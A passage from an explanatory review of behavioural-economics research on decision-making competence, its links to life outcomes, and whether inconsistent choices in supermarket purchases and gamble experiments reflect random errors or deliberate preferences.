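| Rent or mortgage two weeks late | 31.6% | 19.4% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Blisters from sunburn | 25.0% | 27.3% | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Over $5,000 in credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The results for debt are mixed. Low scorers were much more likely to lose a home or have the power cut off, and these differences largely remain after controls. They also went bankrupt more often, but that difference almost disappears after controls, and bankruptcy was strongly associated with low socioeconomic status (odds ratio 8.43). Large credit card debts were more common among high scorers. One likely reason is that banks give higher limits to people with good incomes, and the screening question only establishes that a person has had a card, not what its limit was.

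Without controls, Parker and colleagues found that 23 of the 41 outcomes were significantly more common among low scorers at the 5 percent level. With controls, 12 were, and credit card debt was significant in the opposite direction. These results don't support the statement in their abstract that most outcomes are significantly more likely among low scorers even after the controls. Twelve is still far more than the one or so expected by chance, so the results do support the weaker claim that some serious outcomes are associated with low scores.

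A bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad decision. As Parker and colleagues point out, a divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage, or the other spouse may have wanted it. A person who loses 1,000 dollars on shares may have made a sensible investment that had a bad year, and must have had that much to invest. Some people also take the same risks more often than others. The screening questions separate drivers from non-drivers, but someone who drives to work every day has more chances to get speeding tickets than someone who drives once a month.

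Luck of this kind should average out over 41 items and hundreds of people, as the researchers assume, but hardship doesn't, because the same people face it repeatedly. A household with no savings can pay its electricity bill late even if it made every choice as well as anyone could.

The inventory also omits good outcomes. A person who never invests, drives, marries or borrows will have few bad outcomes to report, but may have missed many good ones. Parker and colleagues would like to see a companion scale of good outcomes. For the same reason, a high score does not necessarily mean a successful life. Among 175 Swedish adults, Geisler and Allwood found no significant correlation between the inventory and satisfaction with life (0.125).

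### Can people's own reports create the link?

All of the outcomes in the inventory are self-reported. If the decision-making scores were too, people with a low opinion of themselves might report both poor decisions and bad outcomes, and the two scores would be related for that reason alone. Parker and colleagues argue that this problem, called shared-method bias, doesn't apply here because the battery measures performance, so people can't raise their score by describing themselves favourably.

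That answers the main worry, but careless answering could still explain some of the results. Participants did both questionnaires in the same kind of group session, and a careless person would do badly on the tasks and also tick some boxes at random. Random ticks make rare events look more common. If one in ten low scorers answered this way, about 5 percent of low scorers would report an event that none of them had experienced. That could account for the gap in drunk-driving charges, which 8.2 percent of low scorers and 2.7 percent of high scorers reported, but not for the 20-point gap in evictions. Shame and poor memory could also distort the answers, in either direction. Checking the answers against court or credit records would settle most of these doubts.

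### From age 19 to age 30

Evidence that doesn't depend entirely on self-report comes from a long-running study of drug abuse in Pittsburgh. It recruited children aged 9 to 13, many of them because their fathers had a substance-use disorder. In a paper published in 2005, Parker and Fischhoff reported results for 110 of the young men, who had taken an earlier, youth version of the battery at age 19. According to their mothers, those with higher scores had shown less delinquency and other problem behaviour. The higher scorers themselves reported less cannabis use and fewer sexual partners. Links remained after the researchers controlled for vocabulary and for performance on tests of reasoning and self-control. Parker and Fischhoff later found that a coding mistake had reversed the sign of the link with social support, which is in fact positive.

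The 2018 paper adds 416 young people, this time of both sexes. The table gives correlations for the two groups combined.

| Behaviour | When measured | Correlation with score at 19 | After cognitive controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, reported by the mother | Age 14 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Number of sexual partners | Age 16 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Cannabis use | Age 16 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Cannabis use | Age 19 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
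| Cannabis use | Age 22 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Alcohol use | Age 22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The cognitive controls cut most of these correlations by about half. Timing is a bigger problem for a causal interpretation, because most of the behaviour came before the test. A boy's score at 19 can't have caused his delinquency at 14, though both could stem from how he already made decisions or from a chaotic home. Only two behaviours in the table, drinking and cannabis use at 22, came after the test. After the controls, neither had a statistically significant link with the score, and the better decision makers drank slightly more. As the researchers acknowledge, having sex or smoking cannabis also isn't necessarily irrational for the person who does it.

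Bruine de Bruin and colleagues cite a study by Weller and colleagues that had the advantage of measuring competence before outcomes. Children who scored low at age 10 or 11 had more interpersonal problems two years later. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also describe a high-school history course that taught students to analyse the decisions of historical figures and improved their scores on the battery. Following students with and without such a course for ten years would test more directly whether competence prevents evictions and debts.

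In the follow-up, 146 people took the youth battery at 19 and the adult one at 30. The correlation between their overall scores was 0.50, or 0.33 after the cognitive controls, which is substantial for two different tests taken eleven years apart. Much of this stability came from applying decision rules, where the correlation was 0.55. The correlation was 0.07 for consistency in risk perception and 0.17 for framing.

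The correlation for framing (0.17) could be low even if people's susceptibility to framing is stable. The youth version had only five pairs of questions, and its reliability of about 0.22 is too low for its scores to correlate strongly with anything. Correcting for measurement error in both tests would raise the correlation to about 0.43, but with 146 people, the uncertainty around that figure runs from almost zero to about 0.8. This study therefore can't show whether the people most easily swayed by wording at 19 were still the most easily swayed at 30.

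### Null results in Sweden and Ohio

Geisler and Allwood tried the adult battery on two groups of Swedish professionals. Among 90 police investigators, the scores added nothing significant to predictions of life satisfaction or daily hassles. Among 111 social workers, the researchers also used the Decision Outcome Inventory, and not one of the five tasks they had kept was significantly related to it. The correlations with avoiding bad outcomes were:

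- recognizing social norms, 0.114
- applying decision rules, 0.075
- resistance to framing, 0.035
- consistency in risk perception, 0.011
- resistance to sunk costs, −0.111

Geisler and Allwood don't report a correlation for the whole battery, but their published figures imply one of about 0.05 for an equally weighted sum of the five tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.24, which excludes the correlation of 0.29 from Pittsburgh but includes one half that size.

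The two studies differ in ways that would weaken any link among the social workers. Only 15 percent of those invited completed the survey. Geisler and Allwood also removed six outcomes from the inventory to suit this group, including infidelity, drunk driving and a night in jail. Infidelity had shown the largest gap in Pittsburgh, where 34.9 percent of low scorers and 7.2 percent of high scorers reported it. People in one profession also have similar schooling and pay. If social position produces much of the Pittsburgh correlation, as the 2015 analysis suggests, the correlation should be smaller in a group like this, as it was.

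Other traits did predict outcomes among the social workers. Avoiding bad outcomes had a correlation of −0.402 with procrastination and 0.318 with emotional intelligence. Geisler and Allwood conclude that a definition of competence should include social skills and attitudes to time. But they measured these traits by self-report, so shared-method bias is a serious possibility here. Someone who feels that their life is a mess may report both more procrastination and more mishaps.

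*Decision-Making Competence, Life Regrets, and Subjective Well-Being in Mature Adults* (2012), a doctoral dissertation from Bowling Green State University, also found no link between competence and outcomes. It used a different battery, published by Finucane and Gullion in 2010, so it is not a failed replication of the A-DMC. Older participants had lower competence scores but better outcomes, which could partly hide a link among people of the same age.

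### Framing on its own

These results are not good evidence that people who are easily swayed by wording end up worse off. The correlation of 0.29 is for a score in which framing is one of six parts. The only direct estimate from the Swedish work, 0.035, has a confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.22, so it is compatible with no link or a modest one. Social workers who resisted framing were somewhat more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.231), but the correlation for police investigators was −0.048. With this many correlations, one or two are likely to be significant by chance.

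Researchers don't know what kind of person is susceptible to framing. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, participants chose between sure and risky responses to a disease, much as in the pesticide item. On average, 67 percent of their choices were inconsistent across frames. How many inconsistent choices a person made was not significantly related to their scores on any of the questionnaires on thinking style or attitude to risk. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, note that earlier studies of thinking style and framing tended to find small effects, and that several used weak methods. Their own two experiments showed each person only one frame, so they could measure how strongly wording sways a group but not which individuals would have changed their answer.

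Research on the real-life correlates of biases has often left out framing. *Real-World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks*, for instance, covers five tasks, including ratio bias and belief bias in logical reasoning, but none on framing. Some recent work on framing and harmful behaviour also measures only choices in laboratory games, not real-life outcomes such as gambling debt. A 2026 editorial, *Exploring the framing effect on maladaptive behaviors*, describes one such experiment, in which Kroker and colleagues stimulated part of the prefrontal cortex with a weak current while people chose between gambles and sure payments. People gambled more after stimulation that inhibits the region than after stimulation that excites it, but only when they were choosing for themselves rather than for someone else.

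No known study tests whether people who are more easily swayed by framing differ in their recorded wealth, debts or health. Parker and colleagues suggest checking people's reports of what went wrong against existing panels that collect data on health and finances. Adding the fourteen framing pairs to such a panel would also test the link with framing directly, and would give a far more reliable score than the five pairs that the 19-year-olds answered.

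## Inconsistency in supermarket purchases

In the Dutch experiment, a careless choice could cost a participant only a few euros of winnings, but supermarket records cover choices people make with their own money, week after week. Researchers have measured inconsistency in such records in the United States, Denmark and China, and their estimates of its cost range from less than 1 percent of grocery spending to about half.

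### Small costs in two American cities

Echenique and colleagues, who proposed the money pump index, used checkout records for 494 households from four stores in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They kept 14 categories of groceries, such as coffee, eggs and ice cream, and treated each brand as one good regardless of pack size. They added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, which gave 26 observations per household.

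Most of the households (396) violated GARP, but the violations were few and small. On average, about 3 of the 325 pairs of periods conflicted. The money pump came to about 6 percent of spending, or $12.80 at the average food bill of $213 a month. This average covers only the conflicting periods, so it doesn't mean households lost 6 percent of their food budget over the two years.

Errors in the price data could explain even this much inconsistency. The researchers used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in about 14 percent of purchases, mostly because they had coupons. Random price errors with the same spread as the coupon discounts could have produced every money pump in the data. The researchers could reject this explanation for about 5 percent of the money pumps only by assuming errors a fifth as large. However, their test rejects too rarely by design, so it shows only that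 price errors are a possible explanation.

*Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) is an early version of the paper that introduced the minimum cost index. It uses data from 977 Denver households that recorded all their packaged food and drink purchases for two years. Dean and Martin sorted 11,517 products into drinks, meals and snacks, and added up the purchases by month. The minimum cost of removing every loop averaged 0.16 percent of a household's spending, and the highest was 2.68 percent. For a household that spends 200 dollars a month on food, the average comes to 32 cents a month.

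Such a low figure doesn't show that the households chose well. Dean and Martin simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, and their average cost was only 0.45 percent. Anyone who shopped at random would surely lose more than that, judged by what they like to eat. The index misses most of this loss because it assumes whichever tastes make the purchases look best. It measures only the minimum waste, and grocery prices varied too little in these data for that minimum to be large.

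When Dean and Martin used 38 categories instead of 3, real households looked less consistent than random ones. The cost was 0.18 percent for real households and 0.01 percent for random ones. Echenique and colleagues had a similar result, with only 3 or 4 of their 494 simulated households violating GARP. Dean and Martin explain that random shoppers buy a little of everything, while real households bought from only about 8 of the 38 categories in a month. Real baskets therefore differ more from each other and have more chances to conflict. When the simulated shoppers instead drew their spending shares from real households, the real households were again more consistent.

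### Half the budget in Denmark

Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, analysed the 2015 purchases of 1,664 Danish households. They treated every barcode as a separate good and every shopping day as a separate observation. They found an average CCEI of 0.51 and concluded from this that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget.

| Study | Households | Goods | Observations per household | Average CCEI |
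|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues | 494 | Brands in 14 categories | 26 four-week periods | 0.97 |
| Dean and Martin | 977 | 3 categories | 24 months | 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,055 | Meat and vegetables | 24 months | 0.95 |
| Crawford and Pless | 1,664 | Individual barcodes | 129 shopping days | 0.51 |

The headline figures of 0.16 percent, 6 percent and one half come from three different indices, which explains some of the variation. But the table uses the same index throughout, and Denmark's figure is still very different from the others.

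Crawford and Pless attribute most of the gap to the number of observations. Adding purchases to a record can lower the CCEI but never raise it, and 129 shopping days give 8,256 pairs to compare, against 325 for 26 periods. Dean and Martin's own index similarly tripled, to 0.48 percent, when they switched from months to two-week periods, though the households did about as well as before compared with random shoppers. Measured waste can therefore rise a lot just because researchers divide the same purchases into shorter periods.

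Crawford and Pless see finer data as an advantage because monthly totals can hide real mistakes. Monthly totals also hide conflicts between purchases that aren't mistakes. Suppose a household runs out of coffee on Monday and washing powder on Thursday. On Monday it buys coffee for 40 kroner when the powder costs 35. On Thursday the prices are reversed, and it buys the powder for 40. These two purchases violate GARP and have a CCEI of 0.875, although the household only bought what it needed.

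Crawford and Pless argue that their method allows for such shopping because a household can aim for a different level of utility each day. That doesn't help in this example, because the stock in the cupboard had changed and the two purchases conflict whatever level the household was aiming for. Both American studies added up purchases over about a month, partly to reduce this problem.

The results can also depend on which goods are studied and how they are grouped. A study of food alone has to assume separability, meaning that how a household ranks baskets of food doesn't depend on what else it buys. Crawford and Pless point out that food purchases can be free of loops even when the household's purchases as a whole are not, so a narrow study can miss violations. Grouping products into categories can also hide loops, and Dean and Martin warn that it can create loops that weren't in the original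 purchases. The number of categories made little difference in Denver, where going from 3 to 38 raised the cost only from 0.16 to 0.18 percent. The Danish study avoids much of this grouping, but it relies on the strong assumption that a household's ranking of today's purchases doesn't depend on what it bought yesterday.

### The missing prices

The largest problem with the Danish estimate is that 98 percent of the prices are missing. Comparing Monday's basket with Thursday's requires knowing what Thursday's goods would have cost on Monday, but the data contain a price only when someone buys the item. An average household bought about 490 different products in the year but only about 8 per trip. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices recorded for that item, calculated the CCEI, and repeated this 1,000 times, then used the average as each household's score.

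Filling in missing prices with random draws can create violations. Suppose coffee and tea each normally cost 40 kroner and are sometimes on offer for 20. A household buys coffee at 40 one day and tea at 40 another day. If the draws set the missing tea price on the first day and the missing coffee price on the second day to 20, the two purchases form a loop with a CCEI of 0.50. But both of those prices may actually have been 40.

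The CCEI depends on the worst loop in the whole record, so a few unlucky draws among thousands of pairs can determine the score. Averaging over 1,000 rounds makes the score stable but doesn't remove this bias, because every round has its own unlucky draws.

A score as low as 0.51 also requires very large price changes. For two baskets to form such a loop, the one the household didn't buy must have cost about half as much as the one it did on each of the two days, so their relative cost must have changed almost fourfold. Longer loops can't explain much, since on average they affected the score in only 7.7 percent of the rounds. A fourfold change is possible for two single items that go on and off special offer, but hard to believe for two full trolleys. The low average therefore probably reflects tiny baskets, filled-in prices or both. Adding up the Danish purchases by brand and month and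 scoring them again would show how much of the gap is due to method.

### What kind of waste?

The CCEI describes only a household's worst purchase, so even with complete prices, a score of 0.51 wouldn't mean that the household wasted half its budget. The 6 percent from the Midwest is what an imaginary trader could extract from the periods in which purchases conflict. The 0.16 percent from Denver is the closest of the three figures to the share of total spending lost, and it is a minimum.

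All three readings also assume that the household's tastes stayed the same. Polisson and Quah show that purchases are consistent with a stable utility function exactly when they are consistent with never overspending to reach a given level of utility. Purchases that violate GARP are consistent with neither, so they can't show on their own whether the household overspent or changed its tastes. Crawford and Pless prefer to interpret violations as overspending because prices, unlike tastes, can be observed. That is a good reason to measure violations in money, but it isn't evidence that households wasted money.

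Two studies looked for seasonal changes in taste. Echenique and colleagues expected more severe violations between summer and winter because people want more ice cream in summer. They found no such pattern. Chen and colleagues found a small seasonal shift among Chinese shoppers. Combining a shopper's spring and autumn purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when the researchers split the same purchases at random. Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 single working people under 40 and scored them as if they came from one person. The cost of removing the loops jumped to about 12 percent, partly because the pooled record was much longer.

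A household's tastes therefore seem fairly stable over months, at least compared with the differences between people. This supports treating the small monthly violations as errors, whether by the shopper or in the data. The same reasoning doesn't extend to daily purchases, because a household's needs can change completely within a few days.

### Worried households

The Danish households also answered questions about stress, self-control and money. Crawford and Pless combined the answers into seven scales, and two of them predicted efficiency after controls for age, income, education and other circumstances. One covers stress and anxiety, such as feeling that difficulties are piling up, and the other covers financial concerns, such as having more debt than one should. A household one unit higher on either scale, normally one standard deviation, had a CCEI about 0.017 higher.

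Both associations are statistically clear but small. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.22 for the efficiency score, so each association amounts to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The seven scales explain 4.5 percent of the variation in efficiency on their own, and about 10 percent together with age, income and the other controls.

Crawford and Pless suggest that worried people pay closer attention to prices, although some experiments have found that money worries impair performance on other tasks. They also argue that the low scores can't be just a by-product of using daily data, because the scores are related to people's feelings. That doesn't follow, because feelings can affect shopping habits that change the score. Someone who buys mainly on special offer will tend to score higher, since the filled-in prices of other goods will usually be above the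 prices that person pays. If worried households hunt for bargains, the finding is evidence of how they shop, but it is little evidence of whether their choices fit a stable ranking.

Households that shop less often also tend to score higher on consistency, because they have fewer purchases that can conflict. Crawford and Pless left the number of purchases out of their main regressions because a household's circumstances affect how often it shops. They report that including the number makes little difference.

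Efficient shoppers in this sample were not visibly better off. Richer households scored slightly lower on efficiency, but this difference disappeared when the researchers added the survey scales to the analysis. Scores did not differ by education, and people who had saved for a pension tended to score lower. The most likely explanation is that people who are short of money shop more carefully, not that careful shopping leads to debt.

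### The same people in the shop and in an experiment

If consistency is a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also do so in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China who had bought meat and vegetables in each of 24 months. The customers made 22 choices between risky allocations in a task much like the Dutch one, but with a simpler screen that offered 11 options per round.

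The average CCEI was 0.946 for the supermarket purchases and 0.941 for the experiment. Simulated random choosers averaged 0.847 on the supermarket budgets and 0.635 in the experiment, so the experimental average was further above the random benchmark. Across people, the correlation between the two scores was −0.011, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.05. The other three common indices gave much the same result.

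Chen and colleagues then looked for correlations within each setting. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks: the risky task, one about sharing money with a stranger, and one about buying ham and tomatoes. In the supermarket data, the researchers compared different pairs of food categories and years. They also repeated the comparisons with a stricter score, which requires a person to buy more of both goods when their budget grows.

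| Scores compared | People | Correlation, CCEI | Correlation, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket and experiment | 1,055 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Different experimental tasks | 302 | 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| Different food categories | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Different years | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

The supermarket scores may be mostly noise, in which case they couldn't correlate with anything. Chen and colleagues have evidence for this from a test that compares each person's real record with shuffled versions of it. They kept the person's budgets in place and shuffled the spending shares at random, up to 10,000 times. For example, if someone spent 70 percent on meat in January and 40 percent in June, a shuffle might swap the two. This breaks any connection between what the person bought and what it cost. A person counts as an approximate utility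 maximizer if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled records score higher than the real one.

In the experiment, 77 percent of the customers passed, but only 23 percent passed on their supermarket purchases. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket (22.5 against 23.1 percent). A customer can fail without shopping at random. Someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month, whatever the price, fits a simple utility function well but can still fail, because shuffling such similar shares hardly changes the score.

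Noise probably explains some of the missing correlation, but not all of it. The correlations between years suggest a reliability of about 0.15 for the supermarket CCEI. For the experiment, the correlation of 0.41 between the risk and sharing tasks is a cautious estimate of reliability. If both scores reflected exactly the same ability, noise of this size would reduce their correlation to about 0.25 (the square root of 0.15 × 0.41). The confidence interval rules that out, but it is consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.2.

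The noise explanation fits the stricter score less well. That score is much more stable from year to year, so a single shared ability should produce a correlation of about 0.45 between scores in the supermarket and the experiment, but the actual correlation was −0.02. Some of that stability could come from a family's steady eating habits rather than skill. The test also compares one person's choices in the experiment with purchases that may be for a whole family, since fewer than 2 percent of the participants lived alone. These problems weaken the test, but they don't make a strong general ability look likely.

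Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may involve several skills, some used in familiar routines and others in unfamiliar problems. People who shopped ten more days a month had a supermarket CCEI about 0.024 higher, but their scores in the experiment were not detectably higher. Within the experiment, people became more consistent with practice, from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. The correlations between tasks may also partly reflect habits people have when using the same kind of screen. Among people who stayed near the middle option in the risk task when the two prices were similar, 45 percent did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of the others.

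The link between consistency and wealth in the Netherlands comes from one such task, so it's risky to treat its consistency score as a measure of how well people choose in general. A narrower skill could still matter for wealth, because choosing a mortgage or a pension is unfamiliar and abstract for most people, and so resembles the experiment more than grocery shopping does.

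## Whether violations are random errors or deliberate choices

A consistency score counts every violation the same way, whether the person slipped, couldn't decide between two equally good options, or meant each choice and would defend it. Choosing a worse option by accident leaves people worse off by their own standards, but those who give up a little money to avoid later regret may be getting what they want. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by showing people their own inconsistencies and by asking them the same questions several times.

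### Showing people the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a violation a mistake if the person would not stick to it after understanding both the rule and their own choices. Their experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw rules that could make choices for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants could accept each rule or choose for themselves, and either decision could determine their pay. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give them C over A. On average, about 85 percent accepted a sensible rule and about 10 percent accepted an opposite one, so they weren't just accepting every rule.

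The second stage presented 33 choices between gambles, including problems from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the rules. People who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it than people who hadn't. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. In 47 percent of the 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 percent they dropped the rule, and in 37 percent they changed nothing. The table gives the results for each rule. The last column shows how often people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule, with the number of conflicts in brackets.

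| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles | Dropped rule | Changed nothing | Changed gambles to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% (7) |
| Irrelevant options | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% (22) |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% (8) |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% (29) |
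| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% (16) |

The rule on irrelevant options requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are on offer. Branch independence requires that if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both doesn't change which gamble a person prefers.

The overall figure of 47 percent depends heavily on dominance, which accounts for two fifths of the conflicts. Weighting every rule equally would raise the share of conflicts in which people changed their gambles to 57 percent. Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts people left unchanged. In a version where rejecting a rule cost a dollar, participants had more conflicts to work through, and the share they left unchanged rose from 33 percent at the first opportunity to 65 percent at the last.

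### Checking the result rule by rule

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment. They reproduced the published totals, then compared how often people repaired violations of each rule and of its opposite, giving each person equal weight. People repaired violations of the rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant options. They conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four rules as mistakes.

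This conclusion is well supported for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested that rule again online with 500 people, who changed their gambles to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts. The figure for the opposite rule was also 31 percent, which suggests that some people follow whatever rule is on the screen. There is much less evidence for the rule about choosing the same gamble again. Participants fixed 79 percent of those violations, but so few had accepted the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts for comparison.

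Bayle and colleagues registered their plan for the new experiment in advance and tested only the rule on irrelevant options, with 451 Americans online. People who had accepted and broken the rule repaired 21 percent of their violations on average, against 7 percent for the opposite rule. The same calculation on the original laboratory data gives 71 and 17 percent. The difference between the rules was in the same direction as before, but this time people left most violations unrepaired. Many participants probably paid little attention or misunderstood the rules, since at least 29 percent must have accepted both the sensible rule, which 78 percent accepted, and its opposite, which 51 percent accepted.

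### Violations that people defend

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found that most violations were deliberate. The main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four rules: dominance, transitivity, branch independence, and a rule that treats gambles with the same odds of the same payoffs as interchangeable. The researchers picked gambles for which regret might give people a reason to break the rules. In this example, one random draw determines which column pays out.

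| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose gamble 2 over 1 because of the middle column, where gamble 2 pays 14 euros instead of 5. They may choose 3 over 2 because of the last column (9 euros instead of 3), and 1 over 3 because of the first (24 instead of 9). These choices form a cycle, but the person has a reason for each one. In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people these gambles at half the stakes, and 21 chose in this cycle.

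Herweg and colleagues treated each person's behaviour on each rule as one case. They called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the rule at the end, and intentional if the person still broke the rule and did not endorse it. Of the 240 cases that fit either description, 70 percent were intentional. Another 140 violations, calculated from their figures, fit neither, for example because the person endorsed the rule but continued to break it. Of all 380 cases with an initial violation, 44 percent were intentional, 19 percent were mistakes and 37 percent were unclear.

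Even the 44 percent may be too high, because a violation can count as intentional when the person does nothing about it. Someone who prefers to make their own choices might turn down a rule for that reason, break it, and then click through the last stage without changing anything. Herweg and colleagues would class the violation as intentional, although the person may never have noticed it. People changed their minds about the rule during the experiment in only 29 percent of the cases classed as intentional.

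### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a chance to revise only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which left out the people most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues also left out people who had not endorsed a rule at the start, the share of violations that were intentional fell sharply for every rule.

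| Rule | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Interchangeable gambles | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The Bonn and Ohio studies also presented the rules differently. Ohio participants saw absurd opposite rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better. Bonn participants did not, and on average 61 percent of them endorsed a rule, compared with about 85 percent in Ohio. They also reviewed all their choices under a rule together, while Ohio participants dealt with one conflict at a time and read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule.

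The gambles also matter, but the high share of intentional violations doesn't seem to come mainly from making regret easy to see. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people in the plainer Ohio format, which hides how the payoffs line up. The intentional share was still between 71 and 87 percent for three of the rules. No one chose a dominated gamble in this format, so there were no dominance violations to classify.

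A third design tested whether people change their answers just because someone asks them to. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then asked them to reconsider pairs of choices, some inconsistent and some consistent. The 237 students who attended both sessions revised 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 percent of the consistent ones. Cycles fell from 38.1 percent of the possible cases to 5.3 percent.

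The students weren't changing their answers at random. They may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. Violations did not decline at all for one rule, which requires people to ignore outcomes that could have happened but didn't. Those are the outcomes that cause regret.

None of these experiments gives a reliable estimate of the share of all violations that are mistakes. That share depends on the rule, the gambles, and how researchers classify people who change nothing. The evidence that people regard violations as mistakes is strongest for the simple rules and weak for independence.

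### How random error can look like a cycle

People can also produce cycles by accident. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but picks the wrong option one time in ten, and researchers ask about each pair once. Someone who chooses wrongly only between A and C will seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 percent. The reverse cycle requires errors on the other two pairs and a correct choice between A and C. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent. In total, 9 percent of people will seem to have cyclical preferences although no one does.

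Researchers can distinguish random errors from deliberate choices by asking every question twice. With a 10 percent error rate, people contradict themselves on a repeated question 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so researchers can estimate the error rate from how often people contradict themselves. They can also check whether the cycles recur. If all the cycles come from random error, only about 0.7 percent of people will show the same cycle both times (0.081² + 0.009²). If 9 percent of people really had cyclical preferences, about 5 percent would repeat the same cycle, even with the same error rate.

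*True-and-error models* apply this reasoning to real data. In these models, people have true preferences at any given time but sometimes answer wrongly, and each choice problem has its own error rate, which can range from 0 to 0.5 (*Individual true and error model*). In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) used such a model with 220 people who judged each problem four times, and found about 3 percent violations of transitivity. An earlier test, *Risky decision making*, found that "very few, if any, participants exhibited true intransitive preferences".

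Dominance violations are harder to explain as random errors. In one problem from the same research, gamble A offers a 90 percent chance of 96 dollars, 5 percent of 14 dollars and 5 percent of 12 dollars. Gamble C offers an 85 percent chance of 96 dollars, 5 percent of 90 dollars and 10 percent of 12 dollars. A is better, but many undergraduates chose C, perhaps because it has two large prizes and A has only one. Such violations became much less common as the experiment went on, which suggests that many people had misjudged the gambles at first.

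Preferences can also change between questions. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C in the morning and C, A, B in the afternoon can make cyclical choices over the day without having cyclical preferences at any moment. *Testing Transitivity* lists such changes, random error and differences between people as rival explanations for apparent cycles.

Random errors can still leave people worse off. A trader can't plan a money pump around them, but someone who errs in one choice out of ten gets the worse option a tenth of the time. Error rates may also differ between people (the "trembling" measure in the Dutch panel is based on that assumption), so a score that reflects only error could still predict wealth.

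### Practice without feedback

If many violations are errors, people should make fewer of them with practice, even without feedback. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from the same 15 sets of gambles five times. The share whose choices fitted a single strict ranking of the gambles rose from 34 percent in the first round to 57.5 percent in the last. The share who violated transitivity fell from 25 to 12 percent, and the average time per choice fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds.

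The improvement was less certain for independence, where violations fell from 32 to 25 percent (p = 0.06). People also often leave violations of this rule uncorrected when they see them.

Some reversals may not be errors, because a person who likes two gambles equally can pick either one. When Dohmen and Gerasimou combined all five rounds, only 11 percent of the participants fitted a strict ranking throughout. Another 15 percent fitted a ranking that allowed ties. Allowing ties is generous, since a tie can explain any single reversal, yet about three quarters of the participants still fitted neither ranking. But no one chose A over B, B over C and C over A every time those pairs came up.

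### How repeatable a consistency score is

A person who makes random errors will get a different consistency score each time they take the test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, estimated reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. In one of their own experiments, 148 people made hypothetical decisions about sharing money with a best friend, doing the task twice on each of three kinds of screen. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the screen, and 0.51 over five months among the 97 people who returned.

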